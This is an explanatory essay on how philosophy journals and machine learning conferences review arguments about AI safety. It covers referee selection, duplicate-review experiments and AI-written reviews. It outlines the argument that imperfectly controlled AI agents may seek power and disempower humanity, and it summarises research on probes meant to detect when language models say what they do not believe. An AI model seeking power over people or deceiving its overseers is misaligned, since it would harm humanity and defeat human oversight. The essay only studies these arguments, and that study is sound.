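# How philosophy journals and machine learning conferences review arguments about AI safety

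## Two systems of peer review and the arguments they judge

Peer review is the practice of having experts assess research before a journal or conference publishes it. These experts are called referees, or reviewers at machine learning conferences. Philosophy journals and machine learning conferences both review scholarly arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The journals publish essays throughout the year. The conferences are yearly meetings where researchers present new work on AI systems, and their proceedings serve the field much as journals serve philosophy. Three of the best-known conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

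### What the arguments are about

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simplest account of AI safety, which defines it as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this account, work on biased algorithms or privacy belongs to the field as fully as work on catastrophe. They also show that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Disputes about whether an advanced AI agent would seek power or resist shutdown concern AI safety in this narrower sense.

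Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match the values or interests that people want it to serve. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises the worry that developers may find it hard to be confident that they have solved it before they deploy the agent and give it a chance to act on its goals.

Much of this work involves no experiments. A conceptual argument draws its support mainly from definitions, premises and reasoning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains a short one, which runs roughly as follows:

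1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and competitive pressure, among other things, may make the imperfect ones attractive to deploy anyway.
3. Some of these imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.
4. Therefore, power-seeking AI agents could disempower humanity, which would be a catastrophe.

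The *Overview* presents the premises as plausible but not certain. A critic can deny a premise, ask what a word means, or show that the conclusion needs a further premise. This argument needs at least one, that agents which seek power over humans have some real chance of getting it. The word "power" is also ambiguous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that few versions of the argument discuss power at length. It also notes that one leading theorem takes power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and that an agent could want this ability out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity. Experiments on present systems bear on premise 3, but they cannot show which sense of "power" the argument requires.

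Longer versions spell out more of the steps. Each added premise closes a gap in the argument but gives referees another claim to doubt. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) tabulates Carlsmith's 2022 argument, which starts from the claim that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research and persuasion. The argument then proceeds premise by premise to permanent human disempowerment.

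### A manuscript at a philosophy journal

Suppose a philosopher writes a paper against premise 3 and sends it to the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS). The journal considers one paper at a time from each author and limits papers to 24 pages. She has no deadline, but she must remove her name, her acknowledgements and any wording that identifies her when she cites her own work. Review is triple anonymous, which the Philosophical Review's *Submission Guidelines* define to mean that referees never learn who the author is, the author never learns who the referees are, and the editors do not learn who the author is until they have made their final decision.

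At BJPS, the editorial office checks a paper's length and anonymity. The chief editors then read it independently and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting, where they desk-reject many papers. A desk rejection is a rejection by editors or chairs before they ask any referee. At least two BJPS editors take part in each one, and the author gets no feedback. Most of the usual reasons concern fit: the paper is not philosophy of science, it does not engage with what philosophers of science now care about, or its point is too narrow. A paper on AI risk must therefore satisfy the editors that it fits the journal before anyone outside the journal assesses its premises.

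A paper that is not rejected at this stage goes to an associate editor, who must find at least two referees, which can take months. The editor invites two people, waits a week for anyone who does not answer, then invites someone else, and may repeat this twenty times. Those who accept promise a report within four weeks, but the journal cannot enforce the deadline. The associate editor then writes a recommendation, and the paper returns to the fortnightly meeting with the reports. If the chief editors find a report inadequate, they can ask for another referee.

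At the meeting, the editors may reject the paper or ask the author to revise and resubmit it, which means another round of review with no promise of acceptance. The author gets six weeks for minor revisions and twelve for major ones. She can also respond to the referees' objections, for instance by explaining where one of them misread her. The revised paper goes back to the original referees if they agree to review it again, and otherwise to new referees, who may raise new objections. The editors sometimes reject a paper after several rounds, for example when the author and a referee reach an impasse and the editors think the referee has the stronger case.

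BJPS puts the final draft online within a few weeks of acceptance. The printed version comes much later, but hiring committees and funders count the online version as a publication.

Other journals vary the steps. Under Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, an area editor rejects a paper without sending it to referees if it seems to have less than an even chance of acceptance, and referees are meant to evaluate papers, not to improve them. Ergo has since dropped the "major revisions" verdict, according to Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. Res Philosophica forwards every report to the author unedited, with the referee's recommendation, and tries to send a revision back to the same referees. Anonymity also varies. Philosophical Studies' *Aims and scope* describe a double-blind procedure, which usually means that the author and referee don't know who the other is, though the editor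 may know who the author is. At one Cambridge University Press philosophy journal, the editor in charge learns the author's name once a paper goes out for review, to help in choosing independent referees.

### A manuscript at a machine learning conference

Suppose a computer scientist writes a defence of premise 3 and wants to submit it to NeurIPS. The 2026 deadlines were 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers, and anyone who missed them had to wait a year or try another conference. She also has to choose a track and cannot switch later. The main track takes ordinary research papers, usually with experiments or theorems. A separate track takes position papers, which argue for a view about what should be done.

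A main-track NeurIPS paper gets nine pages of content, plus references, appendices and a compulsory checklist, but referees are not required to read supplementary material. Conferences desk-reject papers mostly for breaking rules on format, length, anonymity or conduct, whereas journal editors judge a paper's promise. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, about 4 percent, compared with roughly two thirds under the Ergo policy. A conceptual paper that follows the rules will therefore normally get referees' reports, even if it is unlike most other submissions.

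Referees bid on papers they would like to read, and the conference uses the bids when assigning papers. The conference is too large for fortnightly meetings over single papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions, 20,518 referees and 1,663 area chairs. An area chair oversees the referees for a set of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection.

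In 2026 the referees had from 29 May to 25 June to fill in a form. They rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. They also ask the authors questions, ideally three to five, whose answers might change their minds. The area chair then writes a first meta-review, a short synthesis of the reports. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced this step as a pilot, so that authors would know which concerns they must address.

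Authors then have a short period, called the author response, to answer their reviews. In 2026, they saw their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to write a first reply of up to 10,000 characters to each one. They then had a week to discuss the paper with the referees and the area chair. Authors could report new results in their replies but could not submit a revised paper. The referees and the area chair then had another week to talk without them. The area chair writes a final meta-review and goes through the decisions with a senior area chair, and the program chairs oversee the whole process. Authors were due to hear the outcome on 24 September.

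An accepted paper gets a tenth page in its published version, which gives the authors room to respond to the reviews. At least one author must register, and someone must present the paper in person, usually at a poster and occasionally in a talk. If nobody presents it, NeurIPS may revoke the publication. The 2026 meeting takes place in December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

ICML follows much the same stages between January and April. ICLR differs at the discussion stage. Its reviews are public from the day they are released, and anyone with a login may comment under their own name. Authors may upload revised versions for about two weeks, although referees and area chairs may ignore changes that differ too much from the original. Machine learning also has journals, which accept submissions at any time, and NeurIPS (2026) will include 88 recent journal papers in its December meeting.

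### How the two structures treat an argument

For a conceptual argument, the most important difference between the two systems is probably how much revision they allow. If a referee objects that a paper uses "power" in two senses, the author has to choose one and recheck every step of the argument, and some steps may fail. At a journal she can spend twelve weeks on this, and a referee then reads the revised paper. At NeurIPS she can only describe the changes in a comment, and the recommendation is still based on the original submission. This rule may hurt experimental papers less, since authors can often supply a missing comparison by including a few numbers in a reply. ICLR allows more revision than NeurIPS but less than a journal.

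The conference timetable also limits authors' chances to answer objections. After the 2025 decisions, some NeurIPS authors asked why they had been unable to respond to objections that area chairs raised independently of the referees. The NeurIPS chairs replied that giving everyone a fair chance to respond would have added weeks to the schedule and derailed conference planning. A journal editor can wait for an author's response.

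In *How To Alleviate the Referee Crisis*, Hayward imagines a good paper that nine journals referee and reject before a tenth accepts it, by which time perhaps twenty referees have worked on it and done little to improve it. He also thinks the need to please so many readers makes philosophy papers longer and more defensive, full of replies to uncharitable objections. Conference page limits have the opposite effect, because an author who has to cut will be tempted to move her replies to objections into an appendix that referees may skip. The difference between 24 pages at BJPS and nine at a conference is smaller than it looks, though, because the BJPS pages are in 12-point type at one-and-a-half spacing and include footnotes.

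The two fields also differ in how they treat preprints, which are versions of a paper that authors make public before or during review, for instance on arXiv or PhilArchive. NeurIPS and ICLR both permit them, and NeurIPS treats them like published papers when deciding what earlier work a submission should have discussed. BJPS also permits them but warns that a public version slows review by making it harder to find qualified referees who don't already know whose paper it is. It suggests submitting under a different title with a paraphrased abstract. Philosophers therefore have some reason, which machine learning researchers mostly lack, to keep an argument private until a journal has accepted it.

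Publications in both fields help careers. Daily Nous treats articles in peer-reviewed journals as important to a successful career in philosophy, and ICLR says one purpose of review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. But credit earned in one field does not transfer easily to the other. For 2027, ICLR allows an author only one submission on which no author qualifies as a referee, and qualifying requires a paper at a listed venue. The list covers machine learning, language processing, computer vision, general AI and robotics but includes no philosophy journals, so a philosopher with a long record in ethics and no co-author from those fields counts as a newcomer. ICLR concedes that the rule may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers.

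### Why the evidence is lopsided

ICLR publishes its referees' reviews, including those of rejected and withdrawn papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if their authors opt in, as ICML did in 2025. Philosophy journals ordinarily don't publish reviews, and Hayward regrets that so many careful reports are never made public. Even a paper's author may not see everything the referees wrote. BJPS says that its referees sometimes send devastating comments to the editors alone and write more gently to the author.

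People who study review in philosophy therefore rely on what authors and editors tell them. The American Philosophical Association (APA) hosts a survey in which authors volunteer the verdict they received and the months they waited, often without commenting on the referees' reports. Zentrum für Ethik und Armutsforschung's *Peer Review in Philosophy Journals*, a study of the German-speaking world, uses a questionnaire for philosophers and interviews with editors. Such sources can show how long authors wait and how fair they think the process is, but they rarely show which premise a referee attacked or whether the objection was any good. Researchers have to guess that from the published article, which may not exist if the paper was rejected.

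The public record of machine learning reviews is also incomplete, and at NeurIPS and ICML it over-represents accepted papers. Authors cannot see the closing discussion between referees and area chair, and NeurIPS promises to publish only the reviews, the meta-reviews and the discussion with authors. This omission matters because the 2025 chairs noticed that some referees raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. Readers cannot tell from ICLR's final 2026 scores whether an author's reply changed a referee's mind, because the conference reset every score to its value before the author response. It did so after a malicious user of OpenReview, the platform that hosts the reviews, released the names of authors, referees and area chairs for a large share of the submissions in the middle of the discussion period, and reports of threats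 and attempted collusion followed. ICLR also froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended.

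## Who the referees are and how much the choice of referee matters

An editor at a philosophy journal, or a guest editor of a special issue, chooses referees for one paper at a time. She looks for people who have published on the topic, often starting with the paper's bibliography, and can choose them to suit the argument. She might ask one decision theorist and one person who has defended the opposite view in print to review a paper that denies that AI agents will seek power. A conference with 20,000 submissions and a few weeks to assign them cannot work this way, so it recruits a pool of referees first and leaves most of the matching to software.

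### How philosophy editors find referees

Most philosophy papers that get past the editors seem to go to one or two referees, and many apparently go to only one. Of 50 reports that authors filed with APA Journal Surveys between April and June 2026, 38 gave the number of referees. Fifteen authors had one referee, 20 had two and three had three, an average of about 1.7. The authors volunteered these reports, and some may not know about a referee whose comments the editor withheld.

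Philosophy journals rarely say how senior their referees are. Hayward, who edits a journal, says that editors sometimes ask graduate students and that philosophers disagree about whether they should. In the discussion of Hayward's proposal, Michal Masny reported refereeing 18 papers for 10 journals as a graduate student. But an editor will know only a handful of qualified students, and editors' choice of senior referees is limited in the same way. Another participant suspected that a few well-known philosophers receive hundreds of requests a year while many others get fewer than one a month.

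### How conferences match papers to referees

Machine learning conferences recruit previous years' referees, volunteers and, increasingly, authors. For 2026, ICML required authors to nominate a qualified referee for every paper, and anyone who submitted four or more papers had to serve in some role. Many referees therefore have their own papers under review at the same conference.

The entry requirements are modest. Pascanu, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-nomination for reviewing at NeurIPS 2025*, list several signs that a volunteer is ready to referee:

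- a PhD in a relevant field
- two first-author papers in the past five years at listed venues
- ten citations to first-author papers
- earlier refereeing at least twice in a row
- authorship of four peer-reviewed papers, which can include workshop papers

A volunteer reviewer should meet several of the criteria but not necessarily all, so a productive doctoral student can qualify. The listed venues include no philosophy journals, although people with other backgrounds can explain their qualifications in a text box. Area chairs need more experience, such as ten papers at major conferences in their area. ICML expects its area chairs to know several major sub-areas of machine learning. This knowledge helps them compare an experimental paper with earlier work but does not prepare them to assess a philosophical argument.

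The matching software gives each pair of referee and paper a score, which usually combines the referee's bid with a measure of how closely the paper resembles the referee's own publications. The software then looks for the set of assignments with the highest total score, given that each paper needs a fixed number of referees, no referee may exceed a maximum load, and nobody may referee a paper by a close colleague.

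Software that assigns referees by maximizing the total match score can give an unusual paper a poorly matched referee. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one paper. Ana scores 0.9 for a paper on robot training and 0.6 for a conceptual paper on power-seeking, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.3. Giving Ana the robot paper and Ben the conceptual paper yields a total of 1.2, and the reverse yields 1.1. The software therefore sends the conceptual paper to Ben, even though that match has the lowest of the four scores. Some algorithms guard against this by setting a minimum score for each paper, and area chairs can add or replace referees. But even a high score shows only that a referee has written about similar topics, not that she can find a gap in an argument.

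Conference papers get more referees than philosophy papers. At NeurIPS 2021, nearly all submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw them, and the usual number was four. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 referees in 2026, about four per submission and just over four per referee. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which draws on reporting in *Nature*, ICLR gave its referees five papers each and two weeks to review them. A philosophy referee usually gets one paper and at least a month to review it.

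Better recruitment of referees might improve reviews. ICML tested this in 2020 by having candidates review papers outside the conference, after which some became ICML referees. AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020) reports that area chairs found only 14 percent of reviews from the main pool exceeded their expectations, compared with a higher share from the new recruits.

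### What each pool can check

Some papers need both kinds of expertise. In 2024, *Philosophical Studies* published "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" by B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text. If an LLM has beliefs, researchers might be able to read them from its internal activity and detect when its output contradicts them. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods meant to do this.

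In the first method, by Azaria and Mitchell, researchers feed an LLM sentences that people have labelled true or false, record its internal activity, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from that activity. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on ordinary sentences and found that they did badly on sentences containing "not". A probe that had learned to detect what the LLM takes to be true should have still worked after such a simple change.

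The second method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It pairs each sentence with its negation, and the probe assigns a probability to each, p and q. Training minimises

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident about which sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that met these conditions well but still failed to separate truths from falsehoods reliably.

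Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that the problem is more basic than these results show. Truth is not the only property that a sentence has and its negation lacks, so a probe could meet the conditions just as well by tracking whether most people accept a sentence. Before describing the tests, they ask whether LLMs can have beliefs at all. Some critics say LLMs cannot, because they are trained only to predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking what is true might help a system predict text, so the training goal alone does not settle the question.

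A machine learning referee is better placed to check the experiments, including whether the probes had enough training data, whether the authors recorded activity from suitable parts of the LLM, and whether a different training run would have given different results. A philosopher is better placed to check whether tracking the truth is enough for belief and whether the reply to the critics works. If a probe fails on negated sentences, a referee needs both an account of belief and experience with LLMs to tell whether the probe never measured belief or the LLM itself handles negation poorly.

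A philosophy editor with two referees could invite one of each kind. With only one, she has to leave something unchecked or rely on her own judgement. A conference would probably have sent the paper to three or four people who work on probes, because their publications resemble it most. They would be good at finding faults in the experiments, but it's much less likely that any of them had also studied theories of belief. Since *Philosophical Studies* keeps its reports confidential, outsiders can't tell how it divided the work.

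NeurIPS's forms show what its referees are used to checking. To claim the highest level of confidence in 2021, a referee had to be very familiar with related work and have carefully checked the mathematics and other details. The form did not mention premises or definitions, so a referee would have to think of counting them as "other details" herself.

### The two duplicate-review experiments

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on which referees a paper gets. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the organisers chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for two groups to review. They split the referees between the groups at random, and divided the area chairs by hand so that each group covered the necessary expertise. The conference accepted a chosen paper if either group accepted it.

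The chairs of the 2021 conference ran a larger version, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated 10 percent of submissions and gave each copy its own area chair and referees. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and were told to answer the two sets of reviews independently.

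| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row is calculated as if each committee accepted papers at random, at the actual acceptance rate. If that rate is a, the committees disagree on a paper with probability 2a(1 − a). Real committees disagreed only somewhat less often than this.

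The disagreement rate seems much less alarming than the figure for accepted papers, although both come from the same decisions. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers and only one accepted another 203. The remaining 580 were either rejected by both or withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. The committees could therefore agree about most papers even though a paper accepted by one had about an even chance of being rejected by the other.

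Many of the accepted papers were borderline, so this doesn't mean that half of them were bad. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might reasonably go up or down a level, and treating these cases as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16 percent. The organisers later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they preferred the other committee's. These answers covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and the people who replied may have been unusually conscientious.

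The more serious disagreements included 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or a close predecessor that the other had missed. Missed errors matter most here, because a conceptual argument with an invalid step is still invalid if its referees overlook the step. Neither experiment gives separate results for conceptual papers, so it is unclear whether referees disagree about them more or less than about experimental ones.

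For 50 papers in the 2021 experiment, authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores, which might have made the two committees' decisions differ more than they otherwise would. However, the 118 withdrawn papers count as agreements although no committee finished judging them. Without them, the disagreement rate rises from 23.0 to 26.6 percent.

The choice of referee would probably matter more if fewer papers were accepted. If the conference had accepted only the papers recommended for talks or other special attention, the two committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the committees also considered whether a talk would interest a broad audience. But it suggests that a philosophy journal with room for very few papers may have to choose among good ones for reasons that another pair of referees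 would not share.

### Why referees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement by treating each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all referees see in the paper, the referee's general tendency to score high or low, and the referee's particular opinion of that paper. Shared quality and individual opinion each explained about half of the variation that remained after they removed the general tendency. They link individual opinion to differences in expertise and perspective and to subjective criteria such as novelty.

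Referees also notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate claims. Only about a third of the claims from one committee also came up in the other. They estimate that one referee raises about 6 percent of the issues that an unlimited supply of similar referees would raise. Three or four referees would still miss most of the issues, though many may be minor.

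The same analysis found that the paper clearly refuted 18 percent of the criticisms that a reader could check against it. An LLM made these judgements by comparing the reviews with the final papers, so some of the "refuted" criticisms may have been right about the original submission. Even if the true figure were somewhat lower, authors would often have to answer objections that a more careful reading would have prevented.

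Liu and colleagues propose giving all referees of a paper the same checklist, which an LLM has already filled in. In a study with 20 people, the checklist brought rankings of papers closer to the NeurIPS order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared list can direct every referee's attention to the same issues and away from things only one of them knows. This danger may be serious for conceptual papers, because the checklist contains only points that someone can settle by looking at the paper, such as whether a comparison is missing. Referees can seldom settle whether a premise is plausible that way.

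More agreement among referees does not always lead to better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence imagine committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. For papers accepted in 2014, they found no correlation between the referees' scores and the number of citations the papers had received. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores later received more citations. They conclude that the referees were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, and an even worse measure of whether an argument is sound.

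### Later estimates and the gap in philosophy

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, uses a simulation instead. He estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers and how much from the referees, using 134,912 public reviews of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025. He then generates scores for two imaginary committees. They reach different decisions 20 to 25 percent of the time, with no clear trend over the nine years.

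Huang, an independent researcher, used a method that probably underestimates disagreement. Applied to the conditions of NeurIPS 2021, it predicted disagreement on 21.9 percent of papers, while the experiment found 26.6 percent, excluding withdrawn papers. One reason is that ICLR's public scores are the ones after discussion, when referees have seen each other's opinions and moved closer together. The model counts this convergence as evidence of the paper's quality.

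No comparable study of philosophy journals appears to exist, and one would be hard to run. One top philosophy journal received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025, according to Daily Nous. If it duplicated a tenth of them and its editors desk-rejected two thirds of those, only about 13 papers would reach two sets of referees. A useful study would need several journals to cooperate for years, and each would have to find twice as many referees for the duplicated papers.

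Individual stories show that luck matters in philosophy too, but they don't show how often. One author reported in the APA survey that a journal had rejected a paper with an invitation to resubmit. A year later, one of the original referees wrote six paragraphs and seemed satisfied with every change. A new referee wrote one paragraph calling the paper unoriginal and naming philosophers who the author said were already discussed in it. The editor rejected the paper because the referees were so divided.

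### From reports to a decision

A paper's chances depend partly on how a journal or conference combines its referees' opinions. Suppose each referee favours a paper with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A journal that requires both of two referees to be in favour accepts the paper with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A conference that requires a majority of three accepts it if all three are in favour (probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or exactly two are (probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). The paper's chance at the conference is therefore about 0.65, almost twice its chance at the journal.

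The assumption of independence matters. Suppose instead that half of all papers are strong and please each referee with probability 0.9, while the other half please each with probability 0.3. A referee still favours the average paper with probability 0.6, but the chance that two referees both favour it rises to 0.45, because they tend to like the same papers. The chance of acceptance under the majority rule hardly changes, at about 0.59. Requiring unanimity therefore rejects fewer good papers when referees respond to the same qualities, and the experiments suggest they do so only in part.

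Some journals seem to require unanimity. One author reported in the APA survey that, according to an editor at the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, the journal publishes only papers that both referees strongly recommend. Hayward says that top journals reject papers with one enthusiastic and one hesitant report because they have so little space. Mark van Roojen replied that, as an editor, he had generally not rejected such papers without considering the referees' reasons.

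Van Roojen's practice shows why editors usually do more than count referees' votes. If one referee finds a counterexample to the main claim, the editor should not accept the paper just because two others overlooked it and wrote favourable reports. She can discount an objection that rests on a misreading, invite a revision instead of accepting or rejecting the paper, or ask a third referee. Area chairs at conferences can also go against the majority of referees. NeurIPS asked them on its 2021 form to justify any decision that the reviews did not clearly support, and senior area chairs then compared decisions across papers.

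In practice, conference decisions closely follow referees' scores. Huang's model, which uses little more than a paper's average score, the spread of its scores and the year, ranks an accepted ICLR paper above a rejected one about 93 percent of the time. An area chair with dozens of reviews to read has limited time to work out which referee is right about a premise. A philosophy editor has more time for each paper but fewer reports to compare.

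### Too few referees

Philosophy journals now have difficulty finding even two referees. The author who wrote to the APA survey about the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* waited more than six months for the journal to find referees and nine months for a verdict. Other fields have the same trouble. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises data from a submission system that many journals use. Researchers accepted 43 percent of invitations to referee in 2018 and only 22 percent in 2024. The pool of referees grew by 54 percent over the period the report covers, but the number of invitations more than doubled.

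When the first-choice referees decline, the editor has to settle for a referee whose work is further from the topic or wait longer. For a paper that combines philosophy with machine learning, few people are suitable even before anyone declines.

Hayward blames much of the shortage on the repeated rejection of good papers. He proposes that journals publish more papers, make them shorter, and move clarifications and replies to objections into online appendices. Referees would still read the appendices. Journals could also publish the referees' criticisms, which would give referees some credit and a reason to be fair.

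Other philosophers doubted both the diagnosis and the remedy. Jonathan Weisberg denied that there are too many great papers in circulation, and another frequent referee said that much of what he reads needs more work or is beyond repair. If they are right, higher acceptance rates would save less refereeing than Hayward hopes, since journals would still reject most of the papers that now circulate. Brian Weatherson, who also edits a journal, objected that an appendix costs as much to copyedit as the same pages in the paper. Kevin Richardson thought referees would still favour defensive papers, so the main text would become shorter but just as defensive.

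Daily Nous has also published an argument for a market in peer review and reported on *Philosophia*'s award for outstanding referees. The new Alignment Journal pays its referees. Awards and payment may persuade more people to agree to review, but they cannot increase the number of experts on a narrow topic.

Machine learning conferences now largely require people to referee instead of persuading them to. ICML can require its authors to referee because they all submit at the same time and it can reject their papers if they refuse. A philosophy journal could demand a report in return for each submission, but the author's expertise might not match any of the papers then under review. A scheme shared by many journals would work better, but an organisation would have to run it. People who referee only because they are required to also have a reason to do it as quickly as possible.

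### Reviews written by AI

An LLM can now produce a plausible review in seconds. Shortly after ICLR released its reviews in November 2025, Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its software on all of them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. As a check, Pangram also ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, and it classified none as fully AI-generated.

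The 21 percent figure is an estimate by Pangram, which has a commercial interest. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's software with another detector on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's software classified 24 percent of these reviews as AI-generated, and the other detector only 5 percent. Much of the difference concerns reviews in which a person may have used an LLM to improve their own text. Pangram's software put 32 percent of the reviews in this group, and the other detector 61 percent. The true share is unknown because nobody knows how the referees wrote their reviews.

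Some evidence supports Pangram's classifications of individual reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) searched 159,775 comments by ICLR authors and found 58 cases where authors accused a particular referee of using AI to write the review. Pangram had classified 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. Authors probably complained about the most obvious cases, though, so these cases are weak evidence of how well Pangram classifies reviews that a person and an LLM wrote together. AI probably wrote at least several percent of ICLR's 2026 reviews, which amounts to thousands, and perhaps a fifth or more.

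ICLR has not published its own figure for the share of reviews that were AI-generated. It allowed referees to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated, so that they could consider this when judging a review's quality. ICML was stricter in 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies, one banning LLMs from reviewing altogether and one allowing some uses, such as help with understanding the paper. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference found that 398 referees had broken rules they had agreed to, and it desk-rejected 497 papers connected with them.

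Emi found that AI-generated reviews were longer than human ones and gave higher scores, and he describes many of their criticisms as superficial, such as requests for more experiments like those already in the paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* adds that AI-generated reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. If two of a paper's four referees rely on similar LLMs, the area chair has fewer independent opinions than she thinks. The two reports may agree more than human reports would, but only because they miss the same problems.

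The evidence that philosophy referees use AI to write reports is still anecdotal. In April 2026, Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* described a doctoral student who suspected that the more favourable of two reports on a rejected paper was AI-written. AI detectors also flagged it, though the student knew that they can be wrong. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Daniel Weltman said he was 95 percent sure that he had received an AI-written report.

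Publishers have different rules on referees' use of AI. Oxford forbids referees from uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI tool. Elsevier forbids them from using AI to assess a paper or polish the language of a report, whereas Taylor & Francis permits help with language. Editors can do little to enforce these rules, since nobody outside the journal sees the reports. Pangram and researchers who submitted papers to ICLR could search for AI-written reviews only because the conference publishes its reviews.

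One participant in the same discussion gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unfinished philosophy paper of about 5,000 words that he knew ignored a major body of literature. The model's review didn't mention the omission. It listed a few trivial worries, one of them based on a misunderstanding, and recommended publication after minor revisions. It also missed that one of his replies to an objection needed a disputed assumption, which he learned only when he sent the paper to a colleague. This was a single test in which he asked for a general evaluation, and newer systems may do better. Another participant argued that LLMs are more useful for narrow tasks, such as extracting the premises of a section and checking whether the conclusion follows. A referee who uses an LLM this way must still decide whether the premises are true.

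## What referees require of a conceptual argument

NeurIPS and ICML publish their review forms, so authors can see in advance what referees must score. ICLR (2026) also gives its referees step-by-step instructions and example reviews. Philosophy referees seem to have more freedom to decide what matters in an argument. The published paper is often the best evidence of what they demand, because philosophers tend to thank anonymous referees in footnotes for particular objections.

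### The conference forms

Referees at both NeurIPS and ICML mark a paper from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on four qualities. ICML (2026) calls them:

- soundness, which depends on whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the central claims
- presentation, which covers clear writing and how well the authors relate their work to earlier research
- significance, which depends on whether the problem matters and whether other people are likely to build on the work
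- originality, which can come from new insights or perspectives as well as new methods

NeurIPS uses the words "quality" for soundness and "clarity" for presentation, and asks much the same questions.

ICML tells its referees to judge soundness separately from impact. A careful paper can be sound even if its result is modest, and an exciting idea does not lower the standard. A referee should therefore not raise a paper's soundness mark because they worry about AI catastrophe, or lower it because they find the topic far-fetched.

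A conceptual argument could in principle do well on all four qualities. But the conferences give theoretical analysis and experimental results as their examples of support for a claim, and by theory they mostly mean mathematics.

The overall score is harder to apply to a conceptual paper. NeurIPS reserves a 5 (accept) for technically solid papers with "good-to-excellent evaluation, resources, reproducibility", among other merits. Evaluation in machine learning usually means testing a method on data, and a purely conceptual paper contains no such tests. A referee who read the wording literally would struggle to give it more than a 4 (borderline accept), the score for a solid paper whose merits outweigh faults such as limited evaluation. NeurIPS also asks referees to use the 4 sparingly. A more flexible referee might count a careful reply to objections as a kind of evaluation, but that would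 be her own interpretation.

Referees at both conferences also rate their confidence. They can call themselves "fairly confident", a 3 out of 5, without having checked the mathematics or other details carefully. NeurIPS advises area chairs to consider the quality of a review rather than its confidence score, which may reflect the referee's personality.

NeurIPS (2026) has tried to adapt its criteria to different kinds of paper. Authors choose one of five contribution types, and referees interpret quality, clarity, significance and originality accordingly. Nobody can change the type after submission.

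| Contribution type | What the paper contributes | What should support it |
|---|---|---|
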